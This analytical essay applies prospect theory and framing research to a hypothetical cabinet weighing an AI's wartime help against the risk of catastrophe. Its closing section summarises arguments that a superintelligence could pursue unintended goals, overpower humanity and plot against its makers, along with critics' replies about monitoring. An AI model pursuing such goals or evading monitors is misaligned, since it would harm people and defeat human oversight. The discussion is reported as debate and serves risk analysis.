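On average, the students reached that point at a loss of $407 when the alternative was a sure loss, and at $331 when it wasn't. Someone who cared only about expected losses would have stopped at $275 both times. The students were willing to gamble in both questions, but they would risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one, as the certainty effect predicts. The averages are rough because many answers bunched at the ends of the permitted range, $250 and $1,000.

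The table shows how many students followed each pattern. In the mixed version, Weber subtracted $249 from every gain, so the sure option became a gain of $1 and the worst outcome a loss of $249.

| Version | Showed the paradox | Showed the reverse | Neither | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 36% | 15% | 48% | 201 |
| Losses | 30% | 11% | 59% | 172 |
| Mixed | 47% | 13% | 39% | 203 |

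The difference between gains and losses was not statistically significant. In both cases, most of the students who departed from expected utility theory did so in the direction Allais predicted, but they were a minority of all the students. If a cabinet of 20 ministers divided as the students did over losses, certainty would push about six towards the gamble and two away from it. That could decide a close vote, though ministers might not divide this way.

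Earlier studies of losses had disagreed. In a 1989 experiment cited by Weber, Colin Camerer turned small gains into losses by subtracting the same amount from every outcome, and found the reverse of the paradox. Michael Birnbaum did the same with other gambles in 2007 and found the normal paradox. Three further sets of results showed no paradox for losses, but none for gains of a similar size either, so its absence may be due more to the small stakes than to the losses.

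### Certainty, or the chance of losing nothing?

In Allais's first choice, only the sure prize rules out getting nothing. People might choose it because they dislike that possibility, not because they like certainty. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty*, call this dislike the zero effect and designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

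Their 96 participants made six choices between a safer and a riskier option. The safer option had an 11% chance of $8, while the riskier one had a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. The remaining 89% chance paid the same amount under both options, and that amount changed from one choice to the next. The safer option was a sure thing only when the amount was $8, and it was possible to get nothing from both options only when the amount was $0.

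| Shared 89% pays | $0 | $5 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice if certainty matters | Riskier | Riskier | Safer | Riskier | Riskier | Riskier |
| Choice if avoiding zero matters | Riskier | Safer | Safer | Safer | Safer | Safer |

Thirteen people (14%) exactly matched the zero effect in the bottom row, and nobody matched the row above it. Half of the participants made choices consistent with expected utility theory. In an online version that used Allais's prizes of millions, 20% of the 153 participants fitted the zero effect and 7% fitted the certainty effect. Replacing a zero with $1 in the small-stakes experiment cut the share showing the zero effect from 14% to 3%.

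This is a serious challenge to the usual explanation, but the test makes the certainty effect hard to detect, because someone who likes certainty and also mildly dislikes zero would match neither row. In a further experiment with 198 people, the common-consequence effect was statistically significant only when $1 replaced zero, the opposite of what the zero effect predicts.

Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues tested only gains, so applying their explanation to the cabinet is inference. With losses, zero is the best outcome instead of the worst, so the equivalent of avoiding zero would be an attraction to any option that offers a chance of losing nothing. Only a sure loss offers no such chance, so this explanation fits Weber's results with losses, and those from the 19 countries, as well as the certainty effect does.

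The two explanations give different advice about how to brief the cabinet. Suppose an adviser changes "certain defeat" to "a 95% chance of defeat and a 5% chance of a ruinous truce". Defeat is no longer certain, so the certainty effect should weaken and the AI's help should look less attractive. But refusing still offers no chance of escaping without loss, and if that is what the ministers want, the change should matter little. It would matter more to tell them that victory will also cost thousands of lives, because accepting would then offer no such escape either. (If the 5% were a chance of victory at no cost, both explanations would predict a change.)

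Another rival explanation is that the effect depends on how the options are listed. Event splitting means describing one outcome as two or more separate chances of it. In Weber's second experiment, 174 students considered gambles over gains of $25,000 and more. When she listed an 11% chance of $25,000 as a 10% chance and a 1% chance, and divided the other outcomes similarly, the paradox was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when she used odd divisions, such as 5% and 6%, that made the options harder to compare, so students noticing which parts the options shared can't be the whole explanation.

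The 1992 version of prospect theory can't explain why splitting an outcome affects people's choices, because splitting doesn't change the outcome's cumulative probability. The 1979 version can if people weight each chance separately, since two small chances then carry more weight than one chance of the same total size. Weber suggests a simpler possibility, that people count the ways to win and the ways to lose.

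Weber didn't test losses. If splitting affects them the same way, an AI catastrophe would look worse to the cabinet as a list of separate dangers (a coup, a sabotaged power grid, a stolen weapon) than as one figure with the same total probability. When Weber split a sure $25,000 into three chances of $25,000, the students found it somewhat less attractive, but this alone didn't remove the paradox. Sure defeat might likewise seem somewhat less bad if advisers listed the different ways it could happen.

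### From small bets to a war

The cabinet's stakes are real and far larger than those in any experiment. The largest sums in the 19-country study were about two months' household income, and they were hypothetical. In the studies that Blavatskyy and his co-authors collected, the median top prize was $34 when the money was real and $123 when it was hypothetical.

Their analysis also suggests that larger imaginary prizes made the common-ratio pattern more frequent, while larger real prizes made it less frequent. The result for real prizes is shaky, because it loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between studies from the same country. If it holds, experiments with large imaginary prizes exaggerate how often the pattern would appear in a real crisis. The 19-country study disputes this, citing several experiments in which real money made little difference to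 people's answers. Neither study has evidence about large real losses, because experimenters can't impose them on participants.

The options also differ. The students knew the exact probabilities and could compare every outcome in dollars, while the cabinet must compare conquest with a catastrophe nobody has seen, using a probability its own engineers doubt. Weber's gamble usually ended in the same $250 loss as the sure option, whereas the AI would bring either victory or something worse than defeat.

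The word "certain" would probably push some ministers towards the AI, since the shift with losses appeared in every country tested. The experiments didn't measure how much extra risk of catastrophe those ministers would accept, so any figure has to come from a formula fitted to much smaller losses.

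## When prospect theory predicts accepting the AI's help, and when it predicts refusal

The 1992 version of prospect theory gives an estimate of how much risk the ministers would accept. Suppose they count from victory, so that defeat and catastrophe are both losses. Refusing brings a sure loss, which has a weight of 1, so its value is −2.25 × D^0.88. Accepting has a value of −2.25 × w(p) × C^0.88. The ministers accept if the second loss seems smaller:

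2.25 × w(p) × C^0.88 < 2.25 × D^0.88

The 2.25 cancels, and dividing both sides by C^0.88 gives

accept if w(p) < (D/C)^0.88

Expected utility theory has the same rule, but with p on the left and D/C on the right. When C is twice D, the right-hand side of the prospect theory rule is 0.5^0.88, or 0.543. The acceptance threshold is then just under 64%, as in the earlier comparison of a sure loss of $100 with a possible loss of $200.

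The table gives the threshold for catastrophes of different sizes. The middle columns show the threshold with only the bend in the value function or only the weighting of probabilities included.

| Size of catastrophe | Expected loss only | With the bend only | With weighting only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.25D | 80% | 82% | 92% | 93% |
| C = 2D | 50% | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| C = 4D | 25% | 30% | 19% | 25% |
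| C = 10D | 10% | 13% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| C = 100D | 1% | 1.7% | 0.13% | 0.29% |

The last column applies if D and C count something like deaths, and the "weighting only" column applies if they already include the bend.

Under expected utility theory, the cabinet should refuse the AI's help if it brings a 60% chance of a catastrophe twice as bad as defeat, but prospect theory predicts that the cabinet will accept. If the help instead brings an 8% chance of a catastrophe ten times as bad as defeat, the expected loss is 0.8 times the loss from defeat, so the cabinet should accept. But prospect theory gives an 8% chance a weight of 0.149, which is above the limit of 0.132, so it predicts that the cabinet will refuse.

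The two rules agree when D/C is about 0.245, where catastrophe is about 4.1 times as bad as defeat (about 2.6 times with weighting only). So the claim that certain defeat leads factions to accept the AI's help holds only if catastrophe is not much worse than defeat, or if the faction sees it that way. If catastrophe is much worse, prospect theory makes the faction more cautious than expected utility theory does.

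### Why the prediction reverses

Defeat has its full weight of 1 in every row of the table, but the weight of catastrophe changes. When C is twice D, the hard decisions involve probabilities of around 50% or 60%, which people underweight. When C is a hundred times D, a 50% risk is plainly too high under either rule, so the hard decisions involve risks near 1%, which people give about four times their proper weight. The certainty of defeat still inclines the ministers towards the gamble, but their overweighting of the small risk of catastrophe has a stronger effect in the other direction.

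In the 1992 formula, the weight equals the probability at about 38%. Prelec uses this fixed point in *The Probability Weighting Function* to explain the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People overweight probabilities below this point, so they gamble on unlikely gains and avoid unlikely losses. They underweight probabilities above it, so they play safe with likely gains and gamble on likely losses.

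Tversky and Kahneman found the pattern in their 25 students, and they cite a study that found it in experienced oil executives considering large hypothetical sums.

Prospect theory predicts that a cabinet will accept the AI's help when catastrophe is likely but only a little worse than defeat, much as a student gambles to avoid a sure loss. If the AI instead brings a small chance of extinction, the theory predicts that the cabinet will refuse its help and surrender, accepting a certain loss to avoid a small risk of a much larger one, as people do when they buy insurance.

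We can also read thresholds from the students' answers without the formula. The sure loss stands for D and the larger loss for C.

| Sure loss | Larger loss | Threshold if only expected loss matters | Probability at which a typical student found them equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84 | $100 | 84% | 95% |
| $42 | $100 | 42% | 50% |
| $23.50 | $100 | 23.5% | 25% |
| $8 | $50 | 16% | 10% |
| $23 | $200 | 11.5% | 10% |
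| $8 | $100 | 8% | 5% |
| $14 | $400 | 3.5% | 1% |

The students took extra risk to avoid a sure loss when it was at least 23.5% of the larger possible loss, and they became too cautious when it was 16% or less. For the cabinet, the reversal would come when catastrophe is between about four and six times as bad as defeat, close to the formula's 4.1. This is some reassurance that the reversal isn't an artefact of the curve Tversky and Kahneman chose, though the formula was fitted to data from the same students.

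### A faction that expects to be wiped out

The loss ratio depends on whose losses the ministers count. Suppose the faction has 10 million people and another 90 million live in the surrounding region. The ministers believe that the enemy will kill all 10 million if it wins, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million.

If they count every life equally, C is ten times D. Their threshold is 10% under expected utility theory and 6.6% under prospect theory. If they count an outsider's life as a tenth of one of their own, D is 10 and C is 10 + 9 = 19. The thresholds rise to 53% and 67%. If they care only about their own people, D equals C and both thresholds reach 100%, because an AI catastrophe would be no worse for them than defeat.

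Most of this rise is not due to certainty, because it also appears under expected utility theory. As the value of an outsider's life falls to a tenth, the threshold rises by 43 percentage points under expected utility theory and by 60 under prospect theory. In the first table, switching from expected utility theory to prospect theory never moves the threshold by more than 14 points. A minister who wants the AI's help would therefore do better to convince colleagues that the enemy will spare nobody than to stress that defeat is certain.

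### Other estimates

The exact thresholds depend on parameters from a small group of students, so they need checking against other estimates. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. For losses, they found an average exponent of 0.71, a stronger bend than the 0.88 of 1992. Their standard weighting function is

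w(p) = b × p^g / (b × p^g + (1 − p)^g)

where g measures sensitivity to differences in probability and b raises or lowers the whole curve. The averages were 0.68 for g and 0.98 for b, with gains and losses combined. If both were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities.

Some other estimates have no bend at all. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, asked students at the University of Reading about hypothetical gains and losses of £200 to £100,000, and analysed the answers of 41 of them. The value function for losses came out as roughly a straight line in the versions of prospect theory that fitted best. In a simpler model with no bend, they used a weighting function devised by Prelec:

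w(p) = exp(−b × (−ln p)^a)

For losses, a was 0.595 and b was 0.979.

| Size of catastrophe | Expected loss only | 1992 estimates | Averages from Imai and colleagues | Bouchouicha and Vieider, no bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.25D | 80% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| C = 2D | 50% | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| C = 4D | 25% | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| C = 10D | 10% | 6.6% | 11% | 1.5% |
| C = 100D | 1% | 0.29% | 0.88% | 0.00014% |

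All three sets of estimates predict extra risk-taking when C is twice D and extra caution when C is a hundred times D. The switch happens when catastrophe is about 26 times as bad as defeat under the averages from Imai and colleagues, but at about 2.6 times with no bend.

The averages also change the explanation. When C is twice D, the stronger bend alone would raise the threshold from 50% to 61%, while the weighting alone would raise it only to 51%. On those figures, a faction that accepted a 60% risk would do so almost entirely because larger losses hurt less than proportionally, with little contribution from the certainty effect. I'd treat 57%, the 1992 figure for weighting alone, as a rough guide to what the certainty effect might add in that case, not as a lower limit.

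About a quarter of the loss estimates that Imai and colleagues collected bend the other way, so that each extra loss hurts more than the one before. Studies that asked people to choose between two options tended to find a stronger bend in the usual direction and less distortion of probabilities than studies that compared a gamble with a list of sure amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman did. The cabinet is choosing between two options, so if the question format caused these differences, both would make it more willing to risk a remote catastrophe than the 1992 figures suggest. But Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies could be responsible.

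### If the ministers have already accepted defeat

The ministers might instead count from defeat. Refusing then has a value of zero, while accepting offers either a gain of D or a loss of C − D. Loss aversion no longer cancels, and the rule becomes

accept if w⁺(1 − p) × D^0.88 > 2.25 × w(p) × (C − D)^0.88

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains.

The threshold drops from 64% to about 21% when C is twice D, and from 6.6% to about 1.7% when C is ten times D. Under expected utility theory, the thresholds stay at 50% and 10%. The students' answers to simpler gambles explain the drop. Tversky and Kahneman found that the students would accept a bet with an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible gain was at least about twice the possible loss.

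The formula therefore predicts that ministers who still regard victory as theirs will be far more willing to use the AI than ministers who have resigned themselves to defeat, even if both groups agree about every probability and outcome. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with a choice like this one. It suggests that certainty could have two opposing effects. A sure defeat has full weight as a loss, but people who have had time to get used to it may stop treating it as a loss.

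### Small risks of enormous losses

In the bottom row of the previous table, where the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as defeat, the three thresholds are roughly 1 in 110, 1 in 340 and 1 in 730,000. The last figure is not credible because it extrapolates far below 10%, the lowest probability Bouchouicha and Vieider asked about. Their formula fits the students' answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, but it gives enormous weight to tiny risks.

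The 1992 formula has the same problem to a lesser degree, since 1% is below the range where it fits well. "Advances in Prospect Theory", the paper that introduced the formula, also limits its claim about caution towards unlikely losses to outcomes that are "not extreme", and the end of humanity is extreme. If the ministers ignored a 1% risk altogether, they would accept the AI's help however large C was, whereas the formula predicts a firm refusal when C is a hundred times D.

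The formula may also be wrong about very large losses. It depends only on the ratio of D to C, so multiplying both by a million doesn't change its prediction. Bouchouicha and Vieider describe a 1952 thought experiment by the economist Harry Markowitz that suggests the size of the losses matters too. Most people might pay $1 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $10, but few would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of losing $10 million. If that is right, enormous stakes make people gamble even when the larger loss is unlikely, and a cabinet might accept the AI's help where the formula predicts refusal.

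Experiments haven't settled how the size of a loss affects people's willingness to gamble. Bouchouicha and Vieider found no clear effect of size for losses up to £100,000. Etchart-Vincent (2004), in *Is Probability Weighting Sensitive to the Magnitude of Consequences?*, found that larger losses made people more pessimistic when the probability was small, which would push the cabinet towards refusal. When Scholten and Read (2009) tested Markowitz's idea on losses, some people followed his pattern, some did the reverse, and others were always cautious, always bold or inconsistent.

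The gap between the possible losses may matter as well as their size. *Probability weighting and the 'level' and 'spacing' of outcomes* reports that, at moderate and high probabilities of loss, the gap affected the probability weights more strongly than size did, and in the opposite direction. The cabinet's gamble has about the widest gap possible, from no loss to catastrophe.

Fear could distort the weights further. Bouchouicha and Vieider cite studies in which people responded less to differences in probability when the outcomes stirred strong feelings. In the 1992 formula, this would mean a lower d. If d fell from 0.69 to 0.5 (an illustrative value), a frightened cabinet would be more reckless when C is twice D, with the threshold rising from 64% to 86%, but more cautious when C is ten times D, with the threshold falling from 6.6% to about 3%.

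All these calculations also treat p as known. If the engineers can give only a vague estimate, the ministers may respond to the vagueness as well as to the risk. In their experiment, *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017) found that high stakes made people more attracted to unknown odds when a loss was likely. If catastrophe is probable but nobody can say how probable, this effect too would make the ministers more likely to accept the AI's help.

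## Describing the enemy's victory as probable instead of certain

The thresholds so far assume that the faction is sure to lose without the AI. Suppose an intelligence officer tells the cabinet that the army has a small chance of winning alone. Refusing the AI's help then brings defeat with probability q and victory otherwise, so its expected loss is qD. Under expected utility theory, the cabinet should accept if p < q × D/C. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, defeat no longer has its full weight of 1. It has the weight w(q), and the rule becomes

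accept if w(p) < w(q) × (D/C)^0.88

The table gives the acceptance threshold when D = 1 and C = 2.

| Chance of defeat if the faction refuses, q | Expected loss only | With weighting only | With weighting and bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 53% | 59% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 45% | 51% |
| 90% | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 28% | 32% |

When the probability of defeat, q, falls from 100% to 99%, the threshold in the last column falls by more than four percentage points, compared with half a point under expected utility theory. When q is 90%, both theories give a threshold of 45%. At 75%, prospect theory predicts that the cabinet will be more cautious than expected utility theory recommends.

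The size of the drop doesn't depend much on whose estimates we use. With the averages from Imai and colleagues, the threshold falls from 67% to 63% when q drops from 100% to 99%, and to 50% when q is 90%. With the figures from Bouchouicha and Vieider, it falls from 57% to 52% and then to 39%.

The row for 99% is the least reliable, because the 1992 formula fits poorly so close to certainty. According to *Prospect Theory*, people round probabilities and discard very unlikely outcomes before comparing their options. Ministers who round 99% up to certainty would keep their threshold at 64%. If certainty instead has the special value that Andreoni and Sprenger propose for gains, the drop from 100% to 99% would matter more than the table shows.

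### Correcting a claim or rewording it

If the true chance of defeat is 95% and the officer's predecessor said "certain", the officer is correcting a mistake. Under expected utility theory, the ministers' threshold should then fall by 2.5 points. Prospect theory predicts a fall of about 13 points, mostly because defeat is no longer certain and only slightly because the odds are better.

If the ministers are certain to lose without the AI, it is false to say that defeat is "95% likely". Saying it might make them more careful about the AI, but it would do so by misinforming them. This differs from framing because it changes the stated probability as well as the description.

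In a real war, probable defeat is easy to confuse with certain defeat, since people often say "we will lose" when they mean that they can't see how to win. An adviser who forecasts certain defeat may therefore have rounded up from a high probability, and asking for that probability would correct the forecast.

Even when defeat really is certain, an adviser can truthfully describe it in different ways. The adviser can include the chance that the war never happens, or change the point from which the ministers count their losses.

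### A promise made in peacetime

Suppose the country is still at peace, with a 25% chance of war. If war comes, the faction will certainly lose without the AI, and accepting the AI's help will bring a 60% chance of catastrophe. The cabinet is deciding whether to promise never to accept such help.

Before war begins, a policy of refusing carries a 25% chance of defeat, and a policy of accepting carries a 15% chance of catastrophe (0.25 × 0.60). The next table compares this choice with the one the cabinet would face once war had begun. A sure defeat scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

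| When the cabinet chooses | Score for refusing | Score for accepting | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After war begins | 1.00 | 0.95 | Accept |
| In peacetime | 0.29 | 0.40 | Refuse |

This is a common-ratio effect. Both probabilities in the second row are a quarter of those in the first, which doesn't change the better option under expected utility theory. If C is twice D, the expected losses in units of D are 1 for refusing and 1.2 for accepting in wartime, and 0.25 for refusing and 0.30 for accepting in peacetime, so the cabinet should refuse both times. Prospect theory predicts that the cabinet will make the promise sincerely and break it when war comes, even if nobody has changed their mind about the AI or about how bad defeat would be.

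The peacetime threshold is about 36%, so the cabinet would change sides for any p between 36% and 64%, not only at 60%. If D and C already include the bend in the value function, the range is 31% to 57%, so a cabinet facing a 60% risk would keep its promise. The averages from Imai and colleagues give a range of 45% to 67%.

For much of this range, the promise is the choice that departs from expected utility theory. If p is 40%, the cabinet should plan to accept the AI's help and then do so. Prospect theory predicts that the cabinet will rule out that help in peacetime because defeat is still only a possibility.

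The threshold also rises unevenly as war becomes more likely. It stays at about 36% or 37% while the chance of war is between 10% and 50%. It reaches 43% when war is 75% likely, 50% at 90% and 60% at 99%. A cabinet with a p of 60% could therefore keep its promise through months of worsening news and abandon it in the last days before the fighting.

Tversky and Kahneman compare problems of this sort with the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens because he knew he would want something different later. They point out that people usually don't know how another description of a decision would affect them, so ministers in peacetime may not see any need to bind themselves. If they did, declining to build the connections through which an AI could run the army would be a stronger restraint than a spoken promise, because they couldn't undo that decision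 quickly.

In the closest evidence, a question about an epidemic, most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, but preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. The 1992 formula predicts the same switch. But the respondents weren't deciding whether to keep a promise they had made. The near-even split over scaled-down losses in the 19-country replication suggests that some ministers would switch and many would not.

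### "If war comes, we lose"

War planners may never multiply the two probabilities. They are more likely to write that if war comes, the country will lose without the AI. That sentence is true in the example, but it makes defeat sound certain again.

Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. People treat an outcome as certain even though it is certain only if an earlier, uncertain event occurs. They demonstrated the effect with three choices and gave each one to a different group of about 80 people. One participant in ten played for real money.

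| Choice | Took the $30 option |
|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| A 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers the choice above | 74% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

In the second row, people had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. Anyone who picked the "sure" $30 therefore had a 25% chance of getting it, as in the third row. But people in the second row answered much like those in the first, for whom the $30 was certain. In a similar game with hypothetical money in *Prospect Theory*, 78% of 141 people chose the option that was certain in the second stage.

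Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignore the first stage when one of its possible results leaves every option with the same outcome and the problem states the other probabilities as if that result had not happened. In the game, everyone who fails to reach the second stage gets nothing, whatever they chose.

The war plan has the same structure. If peace lasts, accepting the gamble and refusing it have the same outcome, so the planners ignore that possibility. They compare a sure defeat with a 60% chance of catastrophe, and the predicted threshold goes back up from 36% to 64%. A memo that gave the combined odds, a 25% chance of defeat against a 15% chance of catastrophe, would describe the same policies but should lead the cabinet to refuse the gamble.

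The wording "if war comes" would therefore keep the cabinet from making a promise it would later break. That wording would help a general who wanted the AI's help, while giving the combined odds would help an opponent.

This depends on the two policies having the same result in peacetime, which may not be true. If the army has to install the AI before a war, the system could cause a catastrophe even if no war comes, and a visible plan to use it might make the enemy more likely to attack. Ministers who thought about either possibility would have a reason to consider the peaceful years when comparing the policies.

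There is less evidence of pseudocertainty for losses than for gains. In another version of the epidemic question, lives were at risk only if the disease came from a particular virus, which had a 10% probability. If it did, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. People chose as they do when one of the losses really is certain, although the overall chances were 10% of losing 75 lives and 8% of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman give no percentages for this result, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

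### Counting from defeat or from catastrophe

An adviser can also change the reference point and leave the probabilities alone. The table shows the cabinet's original choice from three reference points, with defeat certain and C equal to twice D.

| Ministers count from | Refusing | Accepting | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | Sure loss of 1 | Chance p of losing 2 | 64% |
| Defeat | No change | Chance p of losing 1, otherwise a gain of 1 | 21% |
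| Catastrophe | Sure gain of 1 | Chance p of gaining nothing, otherwise a gain of 2 | 29% |

Under expected utility theory, the threshold is 50% in every row. Loss aversion explains the low threshold when ministers use defeat as their reference point. When they use catastrophe instead, defeat is a certain gain, so the certainty effect now favours refusing the gamble.

The middle row shows how arguing for the AI by insisting that the war is already lost can backfire. With p at 40%, ministers would take the AI's help if they see defeat as a loss they are about to suffer, but would turn it down if they have accepted defeat as their current situation.

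Tversky and Kahneman say that the reference point is usually a state to which a person has adapted, though it can also come from social norms, expectations or hopes. They give the example of someone at a racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. A bettor who has accepted the day's losses sees a chance to win $140 or lose $10, while one who hasn't sees a chance to break even and is more likely to bet. They cite the finding that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. A cabinet that has been losing for a week may still be judging outcomes against its prewar position, but one that has been losing for three years may not.

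Labels can have a similar effect. In some experiments, more people accepted a sure loss instead of risking a larger one when researchers called the sure loss an insurance premium. Ministers might likewise find surrender easier to accept if they think of it as insurance against an AI catastrophe, even though the terms are the same. Nobody seems to have tested this with losses on the scale of a war.

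### What the disease problem tests

The best-known evidence on changing the reference point comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease, one that would save 200 lives for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the sure program when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% of another 155 chose it when it was described as 400 people dying.

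The version with deaths closely resembles the cabinet's choice. The sure loss of 400 corresponds to defeat and the possible loss of 600 to catastrophe. The loss ratio and p are both two-thirds, so the two options have the same expected loss, and 78% of people gambled. The version with lives saved starts counting from the deaths of all 600, which corresponds to catastrophe in the table above, so the problem compares the top row with the bottom one. It doesn't test the middle row, so the 21% threshold is still a calculated figure rather than a measured one.

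Later studies mostly confirm that the wording matters, though the effect is usually smaller than in 1981. In 1999, Anton Kühberger and colleagues combined more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points compared with the original 50.

Other meta-analyses report the result as a standardized effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Kühberger's 1998 analysis of framing studies, with about 30,000 participants, found an average d of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, and the estimate rose to 0.52. A d of 0.6 corresponds roughly to 64% of one group and 36% of the other choosing the sure option.

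In one result from the 1999 analysis, people's preferences didn't reverse when the probabilities were low, which doesn't fit the fourfold pattern that the 1992 formulas predict. This is some evidence against the prediction that a small risk of an enormous AI catastrophe will make the cabinet cautious.

### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two versions of the disease problem may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400 will. Saving at least 200 is better than losing at least 400, so someone who chose the sure program only in the first case would have a good reason.

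Mandel (2015) describes a test of this idea in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*. Participants considered a scenario involving 600 people in a war-torn region and were asked how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. Of these participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The wording changed the choices of those who had read the number as "at least", but Mandel found no effect among those who had read it as exact.

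He also completed the description of the sure option, saying that 200 people would be saved and the other 400 would not. Only 24% then took the number to mean "at least" that many. When he described both options in full, the difference between the two wordings disappeared.

Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested another part of Mandel's argument in their blog post *Exactly*. In an earlier experiment, Mandel had found that 58% chose the sure option when it saved 200 and 26% when it let 400 die. Adding the word "exactly" changed these figures to 59% and 43%. This halved the gap, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant, and he had only about 38 people in each group. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the version with "exactly" in his classes for years.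 Among 250 students from two recent years, 63% chose to save 200 for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die.

The newest evidence also suggests that Mandel's explanation is incomplete. In most versions of the problem, the sure option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die, while the gamble mentions both. Describing both options in full had usually removed the effect, until DeKay and Dou found a small sign of it in 2024 in a comparison with only 97 people. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, put extra participants into the fully described versions, and still found the effect. Incomplete descriptions probably make it larger, but people can respond to the wording even when the descriptions are complete.

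Mandel's objection may apply more strongly to a war than to the disease problem, which tells people to treat its estimates as exact. An adviser who tells ministers that 400,000 people will die if they surrender is probably giving a forecast, and the ministers could reasonably suspect that the true number will be higher. They might then prefer the AI's help because they expect a worse defeat than the adviser described. Giving a range for the deaths, along with the number of people who would survive, would make it easier to tell whether the ministers were responding to that expectation or to the wording.

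More information about the options might also help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let 198 students open up to four cards of extra detail before each of four choices. When students opened one card or none, they chose the sure option 19 percentage points less often in scenarios worded as losses than in those worded as gains, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. The students decided how much to read and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the cards may not be the reason. Most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, and a cabinet that read a similar file might become more cautious because of its contents.

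## Describing the AI danger as certain, cumulative or removable

An adviser can also change how dangerous the AI sounds. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe each time the army hands the system an operation. The adviser could describe this to the ministers as a 5% risk, as a 64% risk over a campaign of 20 operations, as "95% safe", or as a danger that one more safety measure will remove. Some writers would tell them that catastrophe is certain.

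### A title with no probability in it

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, if built, would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can predict its behaviour from those numbers. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, which may not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people alive, and people would lose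 any fight with it.

If the ministers believed this about their own system, they would be choosing between two sure losses, C if they accepted and D if they refused, each with a weight of 1. The certainty effect would favour neither option, and they would refuse because C is larger.

Changing the description from "very likely" to "certain" seldom changes prospect theory's prediction. When C is twice D, the theory already predicts refusal at a 95% risk. The change matters only if defeat is almost as bad as catastrophe. If C is 1.1 times D, a 95% risk scores 0.92 against 1 for sure defeat, so the theory predicts that the cabinet will accept the risk, even though its expected loss is slightly higher than that of defeat. At 100%, the theory predicts refusal.

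The warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies to the enemy too. If the enemy is also about to build a superintelligence, refusing the AI's help ends in catastrophe as well, and neither of the cabinet's options prevents it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third option, an international treaty to stop everyone from building one.

Their claim covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding, which may not describe the cabinet's system. They insist in the book that they aren't exaggerating, but they explain in an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is technically possible.

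Their numbers are nonetheless far above most others. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, puts MIRI's estimate of human extinction at around 95% to 99%, and says that most people in AI safety see a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of AI turning against humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a range of 1% to 40% for an AI takeover. Even a sympathetic reviewer on GreaterWrong, in a post also called *Book Review*, would add "probably" before "dies".

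Critics argue that the book's confidence is unjustified. Kraus thinks that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers want, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, or how people will react to the systems that come first. He points out that engineers can pause AI training to run tests, which nobody could do with evolution, and that cheap AI monitors might catch a more capable system plotting. He also warns sceptics against declaring victory, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, saying the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence its claim requires.

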